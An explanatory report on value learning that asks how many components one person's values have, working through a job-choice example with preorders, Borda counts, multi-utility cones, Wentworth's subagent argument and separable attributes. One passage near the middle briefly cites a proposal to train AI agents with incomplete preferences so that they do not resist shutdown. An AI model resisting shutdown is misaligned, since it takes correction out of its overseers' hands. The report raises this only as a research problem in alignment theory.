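# Dividing One Person's Values into Components for Value Learning

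## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from their choices, statements or other evidence, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act on those values. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes an early case for value learning while introducing a paper by Nate Soares. It argues that a machine will act as its makers programmed it, and that the program may fit their intentions poorly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the usual goal as estimating, from a person's behaviour, a function V that assigns a value to each outcome the person cares about.

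Writing V as one function does not show that a person often ranks the same options differently depending on the consideration. A value learner has to treat those considerations either as several values or as parts of one.

Suppose Mara has three job offers and asks an AI assistant to accept one for her. From best to worst, the offers rank A, B, C for time with her family; B, C, A for pay; and C, A, B for craft, meaning the chance to do the work she is good at and proud of.

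The assistant could learn three values from this. It could also treat income and craft as a single value, career, which leaves two. Or it could split family time into time with her children and time with her parents, and income into present comfort and future security, which makes five with craft. The jobs are the same under each description, but the assistant's choice may differ. For example, if every value has equal weight, counting family time twice turns a three-way tie into a win for A.

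### Rankings and utility functions

A preorder is a relation "at least as good as" with two properties. It is reflexive, so every option is at least as good as itself, and it is transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A preorder may leave some pairs of options unranked. A complete ranking is a preorder that ranks every pair, ties allowed. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a total preorder.)

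Each of Mara's three rankings is complete, but the relation "at least as good in all three respects" is only a preorder, which can leave pairs unranked. In her case it leaves all three pairs of offers unranked, because A is better than B on family time and craft but worse on income, and the other pairs conflict in a similar way. The relation would still rank a fourth job above A if it were identical to A but had a higher salary. An unranked pair is different from a tie, since a tie is a judgement that two options are equally good.

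A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for better ones. If the function is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe Mara's ranking of A, B and C for family time as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the gaps matter too. The standard way to measure those gaps, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose Mara thinks only about income, and B has a utility of 1 and A has a utility of 0. She then says what chance of getting B, and otherwise A, would be as good to her as getting C for certain. If she says 80%, C has a utility of 0.8 and is nearly as good as B. If she says 30%, C has a utility of 0.3 and is much closer to A. Her ranking by income is B, C, A in both cases.

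A utility function of either kind can only represent a complete ranking. If Mara has no view on how A compares with B, any two numbers assigned to them will misdescribe her preferences, because the numbers must either rank one option above the other or rank them equally.

### Components and how they combine

A component is one of the separate values or evaluations that someone attributes to a single person, whatever criterion they use to count them. This report uses a neutral word because different literatures have their own names for roughly the same thing. Philosophers of preference use the term "partial preferences" for preferences that concern one aspect of the options, and contrast them with total preferences, which take everything into account. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses the term "priorities" and models one person as a set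 of complete rankings, each with a weight.

A division is a way of splitting one person's values into components. Family, income and craft form one division of Mara's values, and family and career form another. Some value-learning methods take the division as an input. The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of value labels supplied by an earlier process. It learns how well each option serves each value, and then how much weight a given person puts on each value.

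The aggregate is the single overall ranking or utility function that results from combining the components, and the aggregation rule is the procedure that does the combining. One simple rule is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. It gives an option one point for each option it beats in each ranking and adds up the points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents it as a way for a group to choose a candidate, but it works equally well with Mara's considerations in place of the voters:

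| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with family | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Craft | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The result is a three-way tie. (Letting a majority of the rankings settle each pair does no better, since A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

Another common rule multiplies each component's utilities by a weight and adds the results. This uses more information than the Borda count and can break the tie, but it needs cardinal utilities on scales that someone has chosen. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a driver who chooses between a city route and a highway and gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the highway wins. They also point out that such totals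 depend on the units of measurement. Saying that efficiency matters twice as much to the driver therefore means little until someone fixes the units. If the same travel times are measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores double, the totals become −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route wins with the weights unchanged.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How many values does Mara have?" could be asking any of the following:

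- whether there is a fact about how many components she has;
- whether any evidence could reveal that number;
- whether the answer changes the aggregate.

Mara might have a definite number of values, just as she has a definite number of kidneys. Or the number might depend on why someone is counting, as it does for neighbourhoods in a city. Neither possibility is obviously wrong, and the fact that an algorithm requires a definite number doesn't show that one exists.

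Even if there is a fact about which components a person's values have, the evidence may not be enough to establish it. Suppose Mara has three components and always combines them as a weighted sum with the same weights. All her choices then fit one utility function, so someone who sees only the choices has no reason to infer three components. Flanigan and Si prove a related result. If a case's rating on each priority doesn't depend on any other case, and the person combines the priorities into a single score, then Flanigan and Si's model of several priorities reduces to the standard models that assume one utility function. They also show that some priorities can't be detected from answers to case-by-case comparisons. Asking Mara what matters to her might work better, although people can be wrong about that.

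How the number of components affects the aggregate depends on the aggregation rule. Under a weighted sum, replacing family time with two identical components of half the weight changes nothing. Under an unweighted Borda count, the same replacement makes A the winner. The number of components also doesn't matter if one offer is at least as good as the others on every component, however finely Mara divides them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies agents who are unsure how to weigh several values against each other, and examines when looking more closely at those values would reveal an option that is best on all of them, making weighing unnecessary.

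The troubling case is when there is no correct number of components but the aggregate still depends on the number chosen. The assistant's designer then decides part of what "Mara wants", and neither Mara nor any observation of her can show that the designer got it wrong.

### Ways of counting, and two tests for them

There are at least six candidate criteria for what makes something a single component:

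- It is one of the complete rankings that together produce Mara's incomplete overall preference.
- It is an attribute of the jobs, such as salary, that she can rank without knowing how the other attributes turn out, or a priority that she names herself.
- It is one of the smallest set of rankings that can account for the pattern of her choices.
- It is a statistical factor, meaning a dimension along which many people's answers to questions about values vary together.
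- It is a system in her brain that assigns value to options separately from other systems.
- It is a self, meaning a part of her with its own aims, such as a patient planner or an impulsive spender.

Each criterion must pass two tests. The first is whether it gives a single answer, meaning that two people who apply it to the same facts about Mara divide her values the same way. This can be hard to achieve even when she states her values outright. Flanigan and Si describe someone who wants an automated rule to save as many people as possible. That could mean the rule should save the larger group in as many cases as it can, or that it should never fail to do so. The two readings produce different rankings of rules, and the person may not know which they meant.

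The other test is whether the criterion picks out things that deserve weight in a decision made on Mara's behalf. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user who opens a music service at work to hear calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Its model splits the user into "system 2", which decides whether to open the service and what to start with, and "system 1", which determines how long the listening goes on. Although this split is clear, it doesn't show that the tendency to keep listening deserves weight in choosing what the service plays during working hours. The model itself measures the user's reward by the original intention.

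### Why alignment research usually assumes one preference

Most alignment research avoids these problems by assigning each person one utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the general outlook "preferentist" and trace it to rational choice theory, the branch of economics and decision theory that explains behaviour as the satisfaction of preferences. Economists hoped to infer preferences directly from choices. Mathematical results called representation theorems then showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, usually including completeness, chooses as if maximising a utility function. A utility function is also practical because it is compact, whereas a list of comparisons between all possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation.

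Real people are inconsistent, so researchers usually add noise to their models of choice. In the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. The model has only one U, so if Mara prefers A to B on Monday, with her family in mind, and B to A on Tuesday, after looking at her bank balance, one of those answers has to be treated as an error.

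In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a learner of this kind ends up with by studying the preference model at the centre of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of AI outputs, a model learns to score outputs from those comparisons, and developers train the AI to earn high scores. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that influences the comparisons but is missing from the model's input, such as the objective a person has in mind. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. Suppose Mara answers each comparison by family, income or craft with equal probability. All three offers then get the same score, and the assistant will treat her as indifferent between the jobs, although she ranks them firmly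 on each of those criteria.

This also happens in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues examine a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that pools comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and that training collapsed their feedback into one reward signal. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every preference-learning objective implicitly contains an aggregation rule.

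The usual assumption that each person has one utility function has some merit. Mara can take only one job, so the assistant eventually needs one answer. Some philosophers of economics, including Daniel Hausman, hold that "preference" in economics always means total preference, a person's overall judgment after weighing everything. On that reading, the utility function represents the aggregate and doesn't show how many components went into it.

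Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can summarize several distinct evaluations, but object that this assumes the evaluations can always be put on a common scale. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. They cite experiments in which people show incomplete preferences of this kind. They also object that a preference alone doesn't include the reasons behind it, which a learner needs to predict how someone would judge an unfamiliar option.

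Their alternative divides a decision into three stages. First, a separate procedure for each evaluative concept evaluates the options. Then commensuration, as they call it, combines the results into an overall ordering as far as the person is able to. This ordering may be incomplete, but the final stage still picks an action. For Mara, this would keep family, income and craft separate and allow A and B to remain unranked. However, the number of procedures depends on the number of evaluative concepts, and the account doesn't settle whether "career" is one concept or two.

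Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out how common the single-preference assumption is. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly. These figures describe one part of the field, because the sample came from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite any of four well-known works on learning from human feedback. Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into that technique.

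They also say that the framework commits its users to monism, the view that there is ultimately only one kind of value. Their evidence for this is weaker. Two annotators agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, compared with about 85% on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles. The inference is also doubtful, because a weighted sum of Mara's three components is a utility function too, though it requires a fixed way of trading the components off.

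The review's idea of pluralism also mixes differences between societies with the variety of things one person cares about. Most work on pluralistic alignment concerns differences between people. However, Sorensen (2025) observes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that values also vary within individuals, and *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) introduces a dataset of dilemmas built around conflicting preferences. Flanigan and Si argue that the main difficulty between people is finding a fair rule for making trade-offs, whereas within one person it is learning how that person wants to make them.

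## Components as rankings behind an incomplete preference

A person who can't rank two jobs overall may still be able to rank them in several separate ways. Perhaps the person puts one job above another overall only if all these rankings agree, in which case the rankings would be the components of the person's values. Mathematicians have proved that every preorder (a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked) can be produced in this way from some set of complete rankings. But many different sets usually produce the same preorder, and they can lead to different choices.

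### Why every preorder comes from complete rankings

The intersection of a set of rankings keeps only the judgements that all of them share. If every ranking places x at least as high as y, so does the intersection. If one ranking places x above y and another places y above x, the intersection leaves the pair unranked. The intersection does not weigh one ranking against another, so it avoids the difficulties that Arrow's theorem raises for rules that must settle every conflict, but it often settles nothing.

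*Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (Bossert 1999) sets out the results behind the theorem. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any incomplete preference without ties can be extended to a linear ranking (a complete ranking without ties) while keeping every existing preference. In 1941, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved that any such incomplete preference is the intersection of a set of linear rankings. David Donaldson and John Weymark allowed for ties in 1998 and proved that every preorder is the intersection of a set of complete rankings. Bossert gives a shorter proof, which groups tied options together, applies the Dushnik–Miller theorem to the groups, and then ungroups the options.

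If a preorder leaves x and y unranked, we can add the judgement that x is better, along with everything that follows from it by transitivity, without creating a contradiction. A contradiction would require the preorder to already place y at least as high as x. By Szpilrajn's theorem, the result extends to a complete ranking with x above y, and the same steps give another ranking with y above x. If we collect these rankings for every unranked pair, they all share the original preferences but disagree about every pair that was unranked, so their intersection is the original preorder.

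This procedure builds the rankings from the preorder alone, so they may not match considerations the person actually has.

The theorem also has a version for utility functions. A multi-utility representation of a preorder is a set U of utility functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. Efe Ok published an influential paper on such representations in 2002, and Evren and Ok (2011) developed the general theory in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. They found the conditions for a representation "surprisingly weak" unless the set has to be finite. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) summarise that work in *Partial Representations of Orderings* and note that every preorder has a multi-utility representation.

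One way to build a representation is to define, for each option z, a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity ensures that x scores at least as high as y on every function. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

Mara's three rankings disagree about every pair of jobs, so the unanimity rule leaves every pair unranked. The recipe therefore yields one function for each of jobs A, B and C, which gives 1 to that job alone. These three functions represent her preorder exactly as well as family time, income and craft do, but "being job A" is not one of Mara's values.

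### Different sets, different winners

Many sets of rankings leave all of Mara's jobs unranked. The simplest is ABC together with its reverse, CBA, and adding more rankings to that pair can't create agreement. But the additions do affect the Borda count:

| Set of rankings | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB (Mara's own) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Three-way tie |
| ABC, CBA | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie |
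| ABC, CBA, BAC | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| ABC, CBA, CAB | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |

A ranking and its reverse together give every job the same number of points, so a third ranking decides the result. Adding ACB would make A the winner. An assistant that knew only Mara's preorder could therefore reach any answer, depending on which set of rankings its designer assumed.

There are six linear rankings of three jobs, which form 63 non-empty sets. Of these sets, 39 leave every pair unranked, so choosing among them requires some further principle.

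One candidate rule is to use as few rankings as possible. The order dimension of a preorder is the smallest number of linear rankings whose intersection is that preorder. (If some options are tied, the rankings are of sets of tied options.) Mara's preorder has order dimension two, although she has three considerations. The rule also doesn't determine which two rankings to use, since three different pairs produce her preorder: ABC with CBA, ACB with BCA, and BAC with CAB. And if ABC is her ranking by family time, then CBA ranks the jobs by how little she would see her family, which isn't one of her values.

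Another candidate rule allows any number of rankings as long as each is needed. This rule does admit Mara's own set, because dropping any one of her rankings leaves the other two in agreement about some pair of options. But it also admits the three minimal pairs of rankings and the set ACB, CBA, BAC.

When the order dimension is two, using the fewest rankings has the advantage that the choice between minimal pairs doesn't affect the Borda winner. Every pair of linear rankings that produces the preorder gives the same Borda totals, because the better option in each ranked pair gets a point from both rankings, and each option in an unranked pair gets a point from one.

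That stops being true at order dimension three. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives an example with six options, x1 to x6. x4 is better than x1 and x3, x5 is better than x1 and x2, and x6 is better than x2 and x3. All other pairs are unranked. Since x1 and x6 are unranked, some ranking must place x1 above x6. From worst to best, that ranking must have x2 and x3 in either order, then x6, then x1, then x4 and x5 in either order. It therefore can't place x2 above x4 or x3 above x5, and each of those placements needs its own ranking.

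Under the three rankings that Candeal lists, x6 wins the Borda count with 12 points, ahead of x4 with 11 and x5 with 10. But the three better options have equivalent positions in the preorder, so relabelling the options produces another set of three rankings, with the same intersection, in which x4 or x5 wins.

Candeal extends the example to infinitely many options, where no finite set of rankings is enough. Even when a finite set is enough, the smallest number of rankings needed may be hard to find. An efficient test exists for whether a finite preorder without ties has order dimension at most two, but the same question for any fixed limit of three or more is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

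The number of components also depends on what counts as a component. Candeal points out that a lexicographic ranking of points on a plane, which compares the first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties, is a single complete ranking that no utility function represents. No finite set of utility functions represents it either. Bosi and colleagues instead let a utility function cover only some of the options. Two options are then unranked if no function covers both, and some preorders need fewer functions. This could suit a value such as time with one's parents, which may have no bearing on many choices.

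### What gambles add

Asking Mara about gambles between jobs gives more information than asking about the jobs themselves. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied incomplete preferences over gambles under two standard axioms, independence and continuity. Under independence, if gamble p is at least as good as gamble q, then mixing p with any third gamble is at least as good as mixing q with that gamble in the same proportions. Under continuity, if each gamble in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding gamble in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

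A preorder satisfies both axioms exactly when some set U of utility functions represents it, meaning that p is at least as good as q if and only if every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The theorem requires the possible outcomes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list of jobs does. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo Sr., 2002), a pseudonymous draft of the same paper, traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who wrote in 1944 that giving up completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but didn't develop the idea. Leonetti (2022) later proved a similar theorem for gambles with finitely many possible results in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*. That theorem holds when the full set of outcomes is countable, but not when it is uncountable.

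These theorems also establish to what extent U is unique. Multiplying the functions in U by any non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding any constant and including the limits of the resulting functions gives a closed convex cone. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same cone, and the cone is itself the largest set that represents them. For example, if p does at least as well as q under both u and v, it also does at least as well under 2u + 3v + 7, so adding that function to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents.

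If each of Mara's rankings is given evenly spaced utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the values for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) for family time, (0, 2, 1) for income and (1, 0, 2) for craft. Suppose she compares B for certain with a coin flip between A and C. The two are equal for family time, B is better for income (2 against 0.5), and the coin flip is better for craft (1.5 against 0), so they are unranked. If her components were instead (2, 1, 0) and its reverse, (0, 1, 2), B and the coin flip would be equal on both, and she would be indifferent. Asking about this gamble therefore distinguishes the two sets of components, which no question about the jobs alone could do.

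But it doesn't distinguish her components from all the alternatives. Her three functions add up to (3, 3, 3), a constant, so the negative of each one equals the sum of the other two minus a constant. The cone therefore also contains their negatives, and combining these gives every utility function on the three jobs. The artificial functions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) generate the same cone, so no gamble over these jobs could show which set is Mara's.

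A narrower cone is more informative. If Mara cared only about family time and income, the functions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) would lie along the two edges of her cone, and every other function in it would be a mixture of them plus a constant. These two functions would be the smallest set that represents her preferences, unique apart from the scale and zero point of each function. Adding a fourth job could put all three of her original components along the edges of the cone in the same way, as long as their utilities for that job didn't also add up to 3. This doesn't establish that the edges of the cone are the components.

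One problem is that a component inside the cone can't be detected from the incomplete preference. Suppose Mara also values living somewhere quiet, and this gives the jobs utilities of (6, 5, 1), which equal her utilities for income plus three times those for family time. Adding this component leaves her cone unchanged but changes the Borda result. B beats A by 3 points to 2 with family time and income alone, but they tie on 4 when the third component is included.

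A more serious problem is that the edges match her considerations only if she refuses all trade-offs between them, and most people accept some. Suppose Mara is sure that family time and income each deserve at least a quarter of the total weight, but can't be more precise. The edges of her cone are then (6, 5, 1), which is mostly family time, and (2, 7, 3), which is mostly income. Each edge mixes both values, and together they mark the range of exchange rates she would accept. If she settled on an exact rate, her preferences would be complete and one function would represent them, though she would still care about two things. The shape of the cone reflects how undecided she is about trade-offs, so it can change while her values stay the same.

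The mathematics also allows several interpretations of U. Leonetti mentions a decision-maker made up of several agents, a buyer who judges cars by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style, and a person who is unsure of their own future tastes. Only the car buyer's case clearly involves several values in the sense that matters for Mara.

A value learner could keep the whole cone instead of looking for components. Aryal (2025) concludes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that "the 'utility' of the agent is the cone itself". The construction doesn't require gambles. It adds together the swaps between options that a person considers acceptable, then keeps every assignment of numbers that gives none of those swaps a negative value. Keeping the whole cone avoids an arbitrary division, but an assistant that acts only when all the functions in the cone agree has nothing to recommend to Mara.

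The opposite approach is to pick one utility function that respects every preference the person has, as Robert Aumann proposed in 1962. Manolo Sr. constructs one by listing functions from U and adding them up with shrinking weights. The sum ranks every pair, but the order of the list is arbitrary, and a different order could favour a different job. The sum also doesn't determine the original preorder, so the assistant would no longer know which of its rankings came from Mara.

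### Wentworth's committee

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used the intersection theorem to argue that many systems are better described as committees than as single agents. His argument starts from money pumps, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Incomplete preferences don't cause this loss. Suppose Mara would keep whichever of two jobs she already had, even if she were offered a small bonus to switch. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the bonus. Her refusals never leave her with a job she likes less than the one she started with, but no single utility function describes them.

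A committee can have an incomplete preference even if each member has a complete ranking, because any member can veto a change that they rank as a step down. By the intersection theorem, such a committee can reproduce any finite set of preferences without cycles. The order dimension is the smallest number of members needed. Wentworth calls the members subagents.

The argument also covers preferences that depend on history. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if New York via Washington and New York via Philadelphia count as different states. The traveller can never swap one of these states for the other and so has no preference between them, which makes them another unranked pair that a committee can represent.

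Wentworth's main real-world example is a market. Past trades determine which traders are rich, so two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs his public debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Wentworth complains that alignment researchers are missing basic insights about agents.

Wentworth also applies the argument to people, because human choices often depend on history. Wentworth hypothesises that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers, which would support psychological theories that divide the mind into competing parts, and expects that a complete brain scan would reveal several separate optimisers. The original argument didn't cover uncertainty. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues partly addresses this by supplying a set of utility functions for gambles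 with known probabilities.

### From "can be represented by" to "contains"

We know that a market consists of traders because we can observe them. We could use the theorem to construct a committee whether or not the traders existed. In Mara's case, we could use it to construct a committee from the rankings ABC and CBA just as well as from her actual considerations.

An early objection was that the argument proves too much, since people who believe in subagents usually mean more than that someone's preferences are incomplete. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles substantially restricts behaviour. That is true, but every preorder satisfies this restriction. So if we learn that a committee could represent Mara's choices, we can rule out cycles, but we have no further reason to think that she has parts. Some defenders accept this and treat the committee only as a description of behaviour.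 The argument then works, but it no longer shows how many values a person has.

Incomplete preferences also have other explanations. A person may lack information or the time to think a choice through. Leonetti cites work that derives incompleteness from status quo bias and from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. Preferences can also depend on a person's history for a single reason. Before having a child, a person may have no preference between the children they might have. Afterwards, they wouldn't exchange their child for any of the others. We could model this as a committee whose members favour different children, but the parent's love for the child who exists is a much better explanation.

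Artificial agents could be another case. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training them to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. If the training worked and an agent's preferences had no cycles, a committee would represent its choices even though nobody had designed one. Whether the agent contained anything like separate members would still depend on its internal workings.

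Another objection is that a committee whose members can each veto a change passes up gains that all of them want. Suppose Mara has job A, and an employer offers her B with a $1,000 bonus. The member who cares about family time vetoes the move. If she had B and someone offered her A with the same bonus, the member who cares about income would veto that. If she accepted both moves, she would end up back in A with an extra $2,000, which every member prefers to A alone. Members who could make agreements would allow both moves, and further agreements of this kind would push the committee towards complete preferences, so the strict veto is an odd model of parts that negotiate. Accepting both moves wouldn't prove that Mara has such parts, because a single person who saw both offers coming would also accept them.

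Wentworth's best reply is that evolution should produce subagents more easily than other designs, because any arrangement of subagents with vetoes avoids cycles, whereas other designs avoid them only in special cases that a small mutation could disrupt. This is at least an argument about what is inside the system, but it is a conjecture, and the same selection pressure should favour creatures that don't pass up certain gains. Even if the argument is correct, it is only a reason to expect some subagents in Mara, and it doesn't show which of the 39 sets of rankings they hold.

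## Components as separable attributes and priorities

A set of rankings can reproduce Mara's preferences but have little to do with the jobs themselves. Decision analysts avoid this problem by first describing the options with a list of attributes, such as salary, hours and commute. They then look for groups of attributes whose values a person can rank without knowing the values of the others. Under certain conditions, this leads to a single finest division of the list. But the division depends on which attributes are listed, and some things people care about only show up across many decisions.

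### Three meanings of "separable"

Mara's rankings by family time, income and craft are separate in the sense that they are different rankings, which is all the unanimity rule requires of them.

An attribute, or a group of attributes, is separable in a stronger sense if a person's ranking of its levels doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes. Decision analysts call this preferential independence. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where it fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she also has ten gallons of petrol a week, but without petrol she prefers the bicycle.

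Flanigan and Si apply "separable" to judgements about cases. Suppose Mara's assistant follows a rule for planning her weekends. Her judgement about the plan for one weekend is separable if it doesn't depend on the rule's plans for the others. This is the same property with cases in place of attributes, since a full description of a rule lists its output for every case.

### When the overall ranking is a sum

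The simplest way to combine attributes is the additive form:

u(x1, ..., xn) = u1(x1) + ... + un(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the levels of the attributes, and each function on the right depends on only one of them. If Mara's overall ranking has this form, every group of attributes is separable. For example, when two jobs have the same commute, the commute adds the same amount to both totals and can't affect which is larger.

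Gerard Debreu proved the converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). If at least three attributes matter to a person, the person's ranking is complete and continuous, and every group of attributes is separable, then the ranking has an additive form. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in the attributes never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook made the result a standard tool of decision analysis.

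With only two attributes, preferences can be separable in each and still have no additive form. In Bergstrom's example, u = x + y + xy², more of x is always better, and so is more of y, but no additive function gives the same ranking. The pairs (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If the ranking were additive, we could add these two equalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, which would make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but they score 7 and 8. Debreu showed that an additive form exists for two attributes exactly when preferences always satisfy this condition, known as double cancellation.

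The theorem also assumes that a person can compare every combination of attribute levels. Mara's three job offers don't cover every combination, so she would have to judge hypothetical jobs too, such as A with B's salary. She would also need a complete overall ranking, which she lacks.

If a person's overall ranking had an additive form, the ranking would determine both the components and the exchange rates between them, once we had settled on the attributes. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that any two additive forms for the same ranking differ only in their zero points and in a multiplier that all the components share.

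A person's ranking of options doesn't determine how strongly she feels about each improvement. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is health on a scale up to 1, l is the number of years and c is yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged, so an additive form exists. But if an analyst asks which level of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, whereas the halfway point in the additive form is about 0.45.

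An analyst who collects such ratings for each attribute and adds them up can get the ranking wrong. With the same consumption, the person prefers a life of 9 years at health 0.6 to a life of 50 years at health 0.2, since 0.6 × √9 is 1.8 and 0.2 × √50 is about 1.4. Suppose the analyst instead rescales health (over the range 0.2 to 1) and √l (over 0 to 50 years) to run from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weight. The longer life then scores 1 and the shorter one 0.92. Adding separate ratings also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute counts for the same amount whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer observe that practitioners usually assume this without mentioning it. A value learner that asked Mara to rate the jobs on each component separately and added her ratings would be making the same assumption.

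### Overlapping groups and the finest division

Suppose Mara's ranking of combinations of salary and hours doesn't depend on anything else about a job, and neither does her ranking of combinations of hours and commute. Both pairs are then separable, even though they share hours. One analyst might treat the first pair as a component called "terms of employment", and another might treat the second as a component called "time".

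The economist W. M. Gorman proved a theorem in 1968 that resolves such disputes. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates it and proves a matching result for gambles. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then the following are also separable:

- the attributes they share;
- the attributes in each group that are not in the other;
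- the attributes that belong to exactly one of the groups;
- all their attributes together.

So salary, hours and commute are each separable, and so is every combination of them. The two overlapping components therefore split into three smaller ones, and by Debreu's theorem, Mara's ranking of the three together is additive.

It follows that a finest division exists. Suppose two analysts divide the same list of attributes into separable groups in different ways. Wherever a group from one division overlaps a group from the other, the shared attributes are also separable. These overlaps form a new division at least as fine as either original. Since the list is finite, repeating this process leads to one division that can't be refined further, and every analyst who starts from the same list and preferences will reach it.

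This meets the first test for a criterion, giving a single answer, but only under some conditions. Keeney assumes that preferences are continuous. The separability must also be strict, meaning that an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails because the groups are separable only in a weaker sense. People may well have preferences of this weaker kind. If Mara finds all jobs with no family time equally unacceptable, a higher salary makes no difference to those jobs, though it improves others. The groups in the finest division also needn't combine by addition, as Bergstrom's two-attribute example shows.

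The finest division can also be much finer than the values a person would name. Keeney suggests arranging attributes in a table, with features such as cost and pollution as rows and time periods as columns. Mara's table could have family time, income and craft as rows and the next ten years as columns. She might be able to rank income paths without considering family time or craft, and to rank what happens in one year without considering other years. If every row and column is separable, so is each cell where they overlap, and the finest division has 30 components. One of them is her income in year seven, which is hardly a value of its own. Smith and Dyer mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force that evaluated 43 systems concepts on 134 attributes. The length of that list reflects how much detail the analysts wanted, not how many things the Air Force valued.

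### The same ranking in different attributes

Gorman's theorem takes the attributes as given. If we describe the same options differently, the same overall ranking can have different components. Suppose Mara's utility is u = x + y, where x measures pay and y measures free time. Now define s = x + 2y and t = −y. Since s + t = x + y, the ranking is also additive in s and t. Nothing is lost in the new description, because x and y can be worked out from s and t. The table applies both descriptions to three invented jobs:

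| Job | x (pay) | y (free time) | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 8 |

One of P and Q has more pay and the other has more free time, but s and t both rank P above Q. R has more pay and more free time than P, but s and t rank P and R in opposite orders. Whether Mara's values conflict therefore depends on whether they are described as pay and free time or as s and t, even though her overall ranking is the same either way.

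The number of components can also change with the attributes we choose. Suppose she cares equally about hours with her parents and hours with her children, which gives her two components. If we describe the same hours by their total and their difference, only the total matters, so she has one. We can reduce any utility function u to one component this way, by making u itself an attribute and choosing the others so that they make no difference.

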